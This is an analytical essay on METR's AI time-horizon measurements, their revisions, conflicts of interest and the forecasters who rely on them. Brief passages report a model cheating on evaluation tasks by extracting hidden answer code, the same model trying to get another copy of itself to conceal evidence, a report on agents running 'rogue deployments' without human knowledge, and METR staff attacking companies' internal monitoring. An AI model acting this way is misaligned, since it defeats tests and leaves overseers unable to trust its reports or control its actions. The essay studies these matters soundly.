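METR first measures how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has attempted or finished a task, a researcher estimates the time. Each AI system then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer:

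chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the system's time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the system's chance of success is 50%.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes. Those two points imply a *k* of about 0.6, so the model should succeed on about 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 12 hours.

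In a note that METR (2026) published in January, the researcher Thomas Kwa warned that the horizon refers to the human labour an AI system can replace, not the time the system can work unattended. The system itself is usually much faster than a person. He also asked readers to take the error bars seriously. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

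### From a trend to a forecast

Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of leading systems had doubled about every seven months for six years. To extend the trend, multiply the latest horizon by two for each doubling time that passes. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of about 4.9 hours on METR's current figures. The end of 2026 is 400 days later, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) offers a choice of doubling times:

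| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 41 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 110 hours |

Each row is a projection, and it becomes a forecast when someone picks it because they expect it to come true. That choice matters more than the accuracy of any single measurement. Kwa and colleagues argued that their long-range conclusion would hold even if the measured horizons were wrong by a factor of ten. They were right about that kind of error, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which at seven months each would move a predicted date by less than two years. But if the doubling time is wrong, the error in the predicted date grows the further ahead one forecasts.

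The shape of the trend is also debatable. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis of the newer data, fitted four reasonable models that gave similar results for the past but very different forecasts.

### The revision of January 2026

On 29 January 2026 METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors or AI systems could cheat too easily. It also moved to different testing software.

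| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Nearly all the new figures were within the old error ranges, but they fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR described this as 20% more rapid progress, which is a slight understatement because a 21% shorter doubling time means 26% more doublings a year. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and had spliced their old estimates onto the new series.

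An official statistician would approve of much of this. METR published old and new estimates side by side, kept both data sets public and let website readers switch between versions. It also ran several models on the same tasks with the old and new software, to show how much of the revision came from the change in software. For o3, the new software alone lowered the horizon from 94 minutes to 78, but the overall effect was small.

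The choice of tasks is harder to defend. METR explained that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, "a natural consequence" of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. A statistical office would write the criteria before changing the basket in its price index. METR also retested only 14 of 33 models, because some were no longer available and others had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. It increased the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for only five of them. It relied on estimates for the rest, and the newest models score in this range.

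### The correction of March 2026

Five weeks later, METR found a mistake in its curve-fitting. The software penalized steep curves, so every curve came out too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest, which exaggerated the growth between them. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By October, METR's data file listed Opus 4.5 at 294 minutes, close to its 289 minutes before the January revision.

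METR logged the correction on its website on 3 March, but described the error only as "a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", without giving its size or direction. Seventeen days later, METR (2026) published an analysis by Alexander Barry with a chart of every model before and after the fix. The uncorrected numbers are still available to readers who know to check the January post. An official statistics office would have given the size of the change in the first notice.

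Barry went on to test other choices that METR could reasonably have made. For Opus 4.6 they mattered a good deal:

- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.
- Correcting for errors in the estimated human times might lower it by 25–40%, though he was very unsure of this.
- Pretending that the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes cut it from 12 hours to nine. Better results on easy tasks made the curve steeper, and the steeper curve crossed 50% sooner.

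METR deserves credit for publishing Barry's analysis of alternatives to its method. Most of the alternatives stayed within the published error range, but they mostly lowered the latest 50% horizons. The version that best predicted results on tasks it hadn't been fitted to gave every model the same slope, and METR's data file still used separate slopes in October. Continuity is a respectable reason to keep a method, but METR is known for a steep trend, and its existing method makes the trend look steeper than most of the alternatives do. It would therefore help if METR published its reasons for keeping it.

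### Models that outgrew the tasks

By May 2026 the best models could do so many of METR's tasks that it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR already had a rule that cheating counts as failure, which is a good example of a method firewall. It still published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement.

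METR then had to judge the model's abilities from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from "the long-term trend in AI capabilities". It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The same month, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. It described the results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and Anthropic provided a little more evidence to support this.

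Here METR is using an expectation to fill a gap in its measurements. The Federal Reserve does something similar when it replaces improbable values in its output index, but it later checks the index against a census, and METR has no such census. If a model were far above the trend and the tasks were too easy to show it, METR would miss the case it exists to catch if it relied on the trend. METR did have other evidence, such as Mythos 5's mistakes with nuanced instructions and its poor choices in open-ended research, and that evidence deserves more weight than the trend.

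Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the rest of the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

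That last test is closer to real research than an automatically marked coding problem, but it makes METR's employees part of the measurement. Some of them have published views on how soon AI will do their jobs. A marker who doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote a proposal can't favour either, so hiding authorship matters more here than it did for the old tasks.

Newsroom America also reports, incorrectly, that METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months. The four-month figure comes from the January revision and covers only the period since 2023. People can still confuse the versions even when the old ones stay online.

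### Forecasts by METR and by its staff

Most of METR's explicit forecasts carry an individual's name. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a model of when AI will automate the research that improves AI. He simplified the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters, and his version reaches 99% automation in about 2032. It appears in METR's *Notes*, a section of the website for rough work and speculation, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits it to "a METR researcher". The forecast is therefore Kwa's, but he was also the corresponding author of the original time horizon paper, so the same person worked on both the measure and the forecast.

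In a July note that is more explicit about whose view it gives, Kwa argued that AI coding tools had made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. He wrote that the assumptions and conclusion were his own opinion, that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the maths but no second person had. A disclaimer like this lets staff argue for their views in public without committing METR to them.

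METR also forecasts under its own name. Its *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a pilot study on how automated research might speed up AI progress. The summary begins by extending a trend, which suggests that AI agents may match human researchers at months-long projects in under a decade. According to the summary, some economic models predict that years of progress would then be compressed into months.

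METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June summarizes the conclusions, including that more robust rogue deployments will become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". This official forecast is important, but METR attached no probability to it and named no event that would prove it wrong, so it is harder to score than Kwa's speculative note.

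METR staff also publish forecasts on their own. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now a METR researcher, used her personal blog to predict the longest horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already looked much too low. Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February, and had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed that the true year-end horizon would pass 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

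Forecasters rarely concede an error ten months early. Both forecasts will still be hard to score, because the tasks Cotra had in mind can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours and the November update uses different tasks. Someone will have to decide whether the new tasks count, and Cotra works for the organization that designed them. METR's lists of notes and updates include no regular review of past forecasts that could settle such questions.

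### Donations, free tokens and conflicts of interest

METR gets nearly all its money from donors. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR names charitable foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies, as well as donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Including employees closes a loophole, since many of them are now rich. The rule as METR words it does not mention investors, who may have just as large a stake in what METR finds.

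METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers. Companies charge for their models by the token, so free tokens are a gift in kind. A full time horizon evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, some of them long. METR could presumably buy the tokens it needs for public models out of the $71 million. Otherwise, it could publish the market value of the tokens each company gives.

METR's conflict of interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in the assessments they affect. People also move between METR and the companies it tests, as they do at Epoch. The original time horizon paper noted on its first page that one author had joined Anthropic before it was published.

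### Confidentiality and betting

METR sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organization. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it refers to. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

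These rules protect developers' secrets, but they also separate measurement from forecasting. A METR employee who forecasts the time horizon series but is not evaluating the next model should know little more about that model's score than an outsider does. The Agriculture Department similarly keeps its forecasters away from the crop estimate until the statisticians have finished. METR's rules cannot separate the two jobs when one person does both, which will happen often in a small organization.

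METR lists "forecasting on public prediction markets" about subjects where staff may have inside knowledge among the easy ways to leak information by mistake. If a known METR employee suddenly bets that a model will do well, other traders can guess why. An employee who bet through a friend would leak much less and might profit more, and it would take a conflict of interest rule to stop that.

METR's staff may have information worth far more than a winning bet. On 5 November 2026 METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and two weeks later Anthropic went public in what the Associated Press described as the biggest IPO ever. American officials would treat a figure that could move a share price so much as market-sensitive and fix its release date in advance.

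METR has no set calendar for publishing time horizons. Its policy is to publish one once the model is public and it has "an estimate that we can stand behind", and it warns that it may skip some models. That is sensible for a small team, but METR will take longer to stand behind a surprising result than an expected one.

### What developers can remove

The terms on which METR may publish have varied with each agreement.

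| Work | Developer's powers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 evaluations, autumn 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off the result |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Resident staff at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
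| Embedded assessment at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

In June OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". In September METR (2026) described its Opus 5.5 evaluation as unpaid work whose final text came from Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

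The autumn agreements are an improvement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR and three other groups, each of which works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can only ask them to delay publication, but a group that hopes to be invited back may find that hard to refuse.

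A developer with the right to redact can still remove most of what readers would need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and indicate which findings depended on redacted material. It also printed a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

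Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's central estimate is a doubling in the pace of progress, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check part of the comparison because it uses Epoch AI's capabilities index, but they have to rely on METR for much of the rest, including its judgement of how much of the acceleration AI itself caused.

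Working with unreleased models also affects when METR publishes. Its observations about Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, but METR (2026) published them on 9 November. On 5 November, its assessment of Anthropic had referred to the same model only as "Model 3 Early".

### Access in place of money

METR is independent of company money, more so than Epoch. But only Anthropic can grant access to its unreleased models, so if METR lost that access it couldn't look elsewhere, as a charity can when it loses a donor. Official bodies that depend on others for information, such as the OBR and the ECB, usually have legal powers to obtain it, as do bank examiners, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement.

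METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it needs strong working relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of the exercise, which included a "silent exit option" for participants, for example. If a company can leave without anyone finding out, the published results will tend to cover the companies with the least to hide.

METR's record offers some reassurance that its access to companies hasn't made it lenient. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found new weaknesses, and a joint exercise with Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both companies gave METR further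 access afterwards. But these are only the criticisms METR published, and outsiders can't tell whether it softened others.

Access to AI companies also gives METR information that it could not get through independence alone. For example, OpenAI told METR about cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. Tom Josephs made the same argument for the OBR's closeness to the government.

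The time horizon series needs much less cooperation from developers, because METR can test a model once it is on sale. Yet METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The three without company involvement all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. If METR paid for its own access to every public model, a company that withdrew its cooperation could still end an inside assessment, but it would have no leverage over the series that forecasters use.

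## Forecasters and prediction markets that rely on other groups' measurements

Much AI forecasting comes from organizations that measure little themselves. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, takes most of its data from METR, Epoch AI and the AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel to predict figures that others will publish, and traders on prediction markets bet on some of the same figures. This resembles the arrangement in Britain, where the Office for Budget Responsibility forecasts what the Office for National Statistics will measure, but in AI no law or memorandum sets out the measurers' obligations to the forecasters.

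### From METR's time horizon to a date

One method in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extended METR's trend until it reached a "superhuman coder". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) starts similarly. The forecasters extend METR's trend and guess the time horizon required for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff. They then adjust the date for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's own help with research, and for the chance that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

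Forecasts based on METR's data still depend heavily on judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the forecasting model, wondered whether an automated coder would need a time horizon of one month or one of a hundred years. He preferred a trend that speeds up. When he switched to a plain exponential and kept his other settings, the forecast date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time seen since 2024, the plain exponential gave 2030.

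In 2025, changes to the model shifted the project's forecast more than new data did. Under the settings of another author, Eli Lifland, the central date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later between April and December. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding, a change made partly because the authors had found a bug. Only 0.6 years came from slower growth than expected in METR's measure.

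In early 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The first reason they listed was the switch to METR's revised January series. They also added new models and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, in Kokotajlo's case from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

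A rough calculation shows which of Kokotajlo's changes mattered more. The model uses the horizon at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time, which was about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon is about 12.3 doublings away and a one-year horizon about 10.7. On a plain exponential, the waiting times are:

| Required horizon | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|
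| 3 years | 5.5 months | 68 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 49 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 43 months |

The shorter doubling time brings the forecast date forward by 19 months, and the lower requirement by only six. Some of the faster growth came from METR revising its figures for old models, so the forecast changed partly because of revisions to past data, as the OBR's forecasts do when the ONS revises GDP.

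METR's correction in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons, the ones people usually quote. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the mistake had generally made 80% horizons too short, and that other reasonable curves would raise them by up to 100%. A 100% increase is one doubling, so models would reach a given 80% horizon four months sooner. The correction therefore gave the AI Futures Project a reason to move its dates slightly earlier, even though it seemed to show less AI progress.

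The December post also complicates Zheng Jingping's argument for keeping forecasters inside the statistical office, because an outside forecaster who worked closely with the data spotted a fault in METR's method, although only METR could change it. Kokotajlo noticed that a model could get better at some tasks and end up with a shorter measured horizon. Three months later, METR published an example using Opus 4.6.

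### The November 2026 update

By August the project was looking for alternatives to the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses" as a guide to when coding would be automated. They added two measures, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest uplift model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

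All three measures gave similar dates, which the authors found mildly encouraging. But the new method still relied on METR, because Kokotajlo's estimate of current uplift drew partly on a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. The estimate also drew on a survey of Anthropic's staff, who had reasons to think well of their own product and reported a speed-up of about four times.

The forecasts then moved much further in response to METR's November report that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which fits 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

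Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50%. A company with such an AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. All the update's authors now expect one in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They called METR's report the "single biggest source" of the change, but they also tried other methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
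|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on Epoch's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

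The five methods use overlapping data, so they provide fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. The last method depends directly on METR. The other four offer some separate support for a date in 2027 or 2028, though the figures on automated tasks come from Anthropic, the company METR was assessing.

METR's estimate was also less certain than the forecast based on it. It came from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth on that index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. If the true acceleration were 1.4 and AI's share still 80%, AI's contribution would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. The 80% was METR's guess. Anthropic had redacted much of the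 evidence behind it, so the forecasters couldn't check that evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of what it saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

A surprising measurement should make a forecaster doubt both the forecast and the measurement. Suppose the 4% was a fair starting point, and METR had an 80% chance of reporting a speed-up this large if it was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The probability that it was real would then be

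(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

The probability would pass 50% only if the chance of a false alarm were below about 3%. The authors had good reasons to distrust their own 4% estimate, including flaws they already saw in their model, so they may well have been right to change their minds, but doing so required a lot of trust in METR.

### Several forecasts with the same error

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several other forecasters who revised their dates after METR's report, and asks whether they were really so sensitive to the points on one graph. He thought they should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying months earlier about their own progress. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so he wasn't dismissing their conclusion.

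METR's time horizon had already taken on a similar role. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025), a summary of a talk by Cozmin Ududec of Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the horizon's seven-month doubling as "load-bearing" for predictions about AI's economic effects and risks.

Averaging forecasts helps only with errors that the forecasters don't share. Suppose every forecaster's date has an error with a standard deviation of 12 months from a common data series, and a separate error of the same size from personal judgement. A single forecast then has a standard deviation of about 17 months. The average of nine has

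√(12² + 12²/9) ≈ 12.6 months.

Someone who thought the nine organizations' forecasts were independent would expect an error of less than six months (17 ÷ 3). But because the forecasts rely on the same METR figures, nine organizations with separate staff and funders could agree closely on a date and all be wrong by a year. Official forecasters face the same problem when they use one set of national accounts. Statistical offices can check those accounts against tax returns and surveys, but there are few such checks for METR's figures on Anthropic.

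### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, about 60 "superforecasters" with excellent records on geopolitical questions, and about 1,400 members of the public. Other groups measure most of the outcomes that the panel forecasts. For example, Epoch measures FrontierMath scores, and METR measures the time horizon, which panellists forecast in the survey wave described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

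Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compared forecasts with results in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most had been too low:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
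| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The 94% score on FrontierMath is hard to compare with forecasts from 2025, because Epoch later audited the benchmark and corrected its answer key. The panellists who made the forecasts had no say in the audit. Their forecasts were still too low, since scores on the old version had passed Todd's figure a year early, but an evaluator would have to choose which version to use when measuring how far off they were.

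The panel did even worse on mathematical discovery. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. That doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but few people who expected a solution so soon would have put the chance by 2040 at only 60%.

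Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. However, Todd is only one panellist, he chose what to compare, and he had argued in 2025 that advanced AI might arrive by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's own scoring still supports his comparison on benchmarks. The institute evaluated 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament on existential risks, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, superforecasters most of all. Neither group controlled the results, but their independence from the measurer didn't stop them from underestimating AI progress.

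The Forecasting Research Institute produces the measurements for some of the questions it asks forecasters. One LEAP question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after an outside critic explained that it had misdescribed the answers. The institute also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, and asked superforecasters when AI would beat that benchmark. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary left out important nuance. Good Judgment also has an interest in the answer, because it sells superforecasters' services.

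The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a new round of human forecasts and updated questions for autumn 2026. Both changes could affect when AI passes the human score, so the institute needs the same method firewall as Epoch or METR when it forecasts that date.

### Betting on a benchmark score

On the prediction market Polymarket, traders could bet on whether an AI model would score 90% on FrontierMath. The contract named Epoch AI as the main source for settling the bet. Each "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means traders think the chance is about 30%.

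Suppose Epoch tests a new model and it scores 93%. Until Epoch publishes, the price stays near 30 cents, but anyone who has seen the result knows that each share will soon be worth about $1. That person can buy shares and make up to 70 cents on each. Someone who knows that a model has failed can also profit, by betting on "no". The most likely insiders are Epoch's staff and employees of the model's developer, who may have run the test themselves.

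The profits are small because few people trade on a single benchmark, and buying pushes up the price. If sellers offer 100 shares at each price from 30 to 89 cents, an insider who buys them all pays $3,570 for 6,000 shares and makes $2,430.

Epoch's staff could also affect how a contract settles, besides trading on what they know. They decide which version of the benchmark counts and when to publish results, and the timing could settle a contract with a deadline. Epoch's 2026 audit suggested that even a perfect mathematician would have struggled to score 90% against the old answer key. An employee who had bet on "yes" would have had a financial reason to support that audit, even though Epoch ought to have done it anyway.

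Bets on AI companies have already aroused suspicion. In late 2025 a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon made about $1 million betting on Google's list of the year's most-searched people. It had earlier won about $150,000 on the release date of Google's Gemini 3 model, and other traders suspected a Google insider. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. Neither case involved a benchmark score, but benchmark staff also have confidential information they could bet on. Polymarket shows trades publicly without the account owners' names, so an employer with a clear rule may be better able than other traders to identify an insider.

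### What a separate measurer can't prevent

The AI Futures Project could not alter METR's estimate to protect its own forecast, and it openly reported that its model had given the result less than a 4% chance. A separate measurer is also unlikely to withhold an unfavorable figure to help a forecaster, because it gains nothing by doing so.

Forecasters who rely on other groups' measurements can still grade their own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They used the lowest figure as their headline and published the other two. By August, with more data, the project put the pace at 70–90%. Readers can check this grading because other groups measured the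 outcomes, but Lifland and Kokotajlo still decided which predictions to count and how to combine them.

The groups are also not fully separate. For its *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight experts and ten superforecasters about the effects of faster AI research. Kokotajlo disclosed in December 2025 that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines. He didn't say what it was, so readers who wanted to take it into account had to trust him.

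Forecasters who rely on another group's data series can also find that it ends or becomes unreliable. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have "basically given up on measuring horizon lengths" by 2027, because longer tasks are so expensive to build and to test on people. Five months later METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A forecaster inside METR could have argued for spending more on long tasks, but the AI Futures Project could only look for other data, and much of what it found came from Anthropic.

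## Which official rules an AI measuring and forecasting group could adopt

Unlike the AI Futures Project, a group that both measures and forecasts can repair a data series that stops being useful. But it needs internal rules to control the conflict of interest between the two roles. Official bodies use ten rules that could help. The verdicts below are for a group of about 40 people, roughly twice Epoch's size in 2025.

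| Rule | Conflict it prevents | Cost to a small group | What it needs | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies or teams | Forecasters shaping the outturn | Two sets of managers; less shared expertise | Money for two bodies, or a decision to split teams | Teams yes, bodies no |
| Release calendar | Convenient timing | Some results wait | A decision | Yes, if dates follow launches |
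| Equal access | Clients or donors acting on early results | Income from private briefings | A decision | Yes |
| Notice of method changes | Choosing a method to suit a forecast | Slower repairs; retests of old models | A decision and a computing budget | Yes |
| Revisions policy and archive | Quietly rewriting the record | Record-keeping | A decision | Yes |
| Separate sign-off for data and forecasts | Forecasters approving the figures that score them | One senior researcher gives up forecasting | A decision | Yes |
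| Published forecast evaluation | Generous self-marking | A few weeks' work a year | A decision | Yes |
| Funding separation | Yielding to payers | Refused income | Willing donors; full protection takes a statute or tax funding | Partly |
| Limits on staff trading | Private gain | Some recruits decline | A decision, written into contracts | Yes |
| Outside review | Faults that insiders overlook | Staff time; showing secret tasks to reviewers | A willing reviewer; only a statute can compel it | Partly |

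Splitting 40 people into two organizations would mean two boards, two directors and two rounds of fundraising, and the forecasters would lose their say over what to measure. The American energy and crop agencies have managed with internal boundaries between data production and forecasting.

### Rules that need only a decision

Separate sign-off gives the most protection for the effort it takes. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025), which binds producers of British official statistics, requires a chief statistician to approve the methods, content and timing of releases, as well as major revisions and decisions to end a series. An AI trend group could give one senior researcher these powers over its measurements and bar that person from forecasting them. Someone else would sign off the forecasts. Both would still answer to a director who wants the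 group to look good, so the director should have to publish any decision to overrule the researcher in charge of measurement.

Disclosure wouldn't achieve the same thing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators of AI, argues that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. A public prediction is more like an ideological commitment than a financial one. A researcher who has publicly predicted automated coding in 2028 can disclose that in every report and still check a score that contradicts the prediction more carefully than one that supports it.

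Notice of method changes is probably the most expensive of these rules. The British code asks producers to warn users of a change, explain its nature and extent, and recalculate past figures where possible so that the series stays consistent. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, shows how much work this could take for METR's time horizon. He compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original tasks and those it introduced in January 2026. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.39. METR's old doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and

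165 ÷ 1.206 ≈ 137 days,

which is close to the 131 days that METR reported after the change. A chart that joined old figures to new ones would therefore mix two scales.

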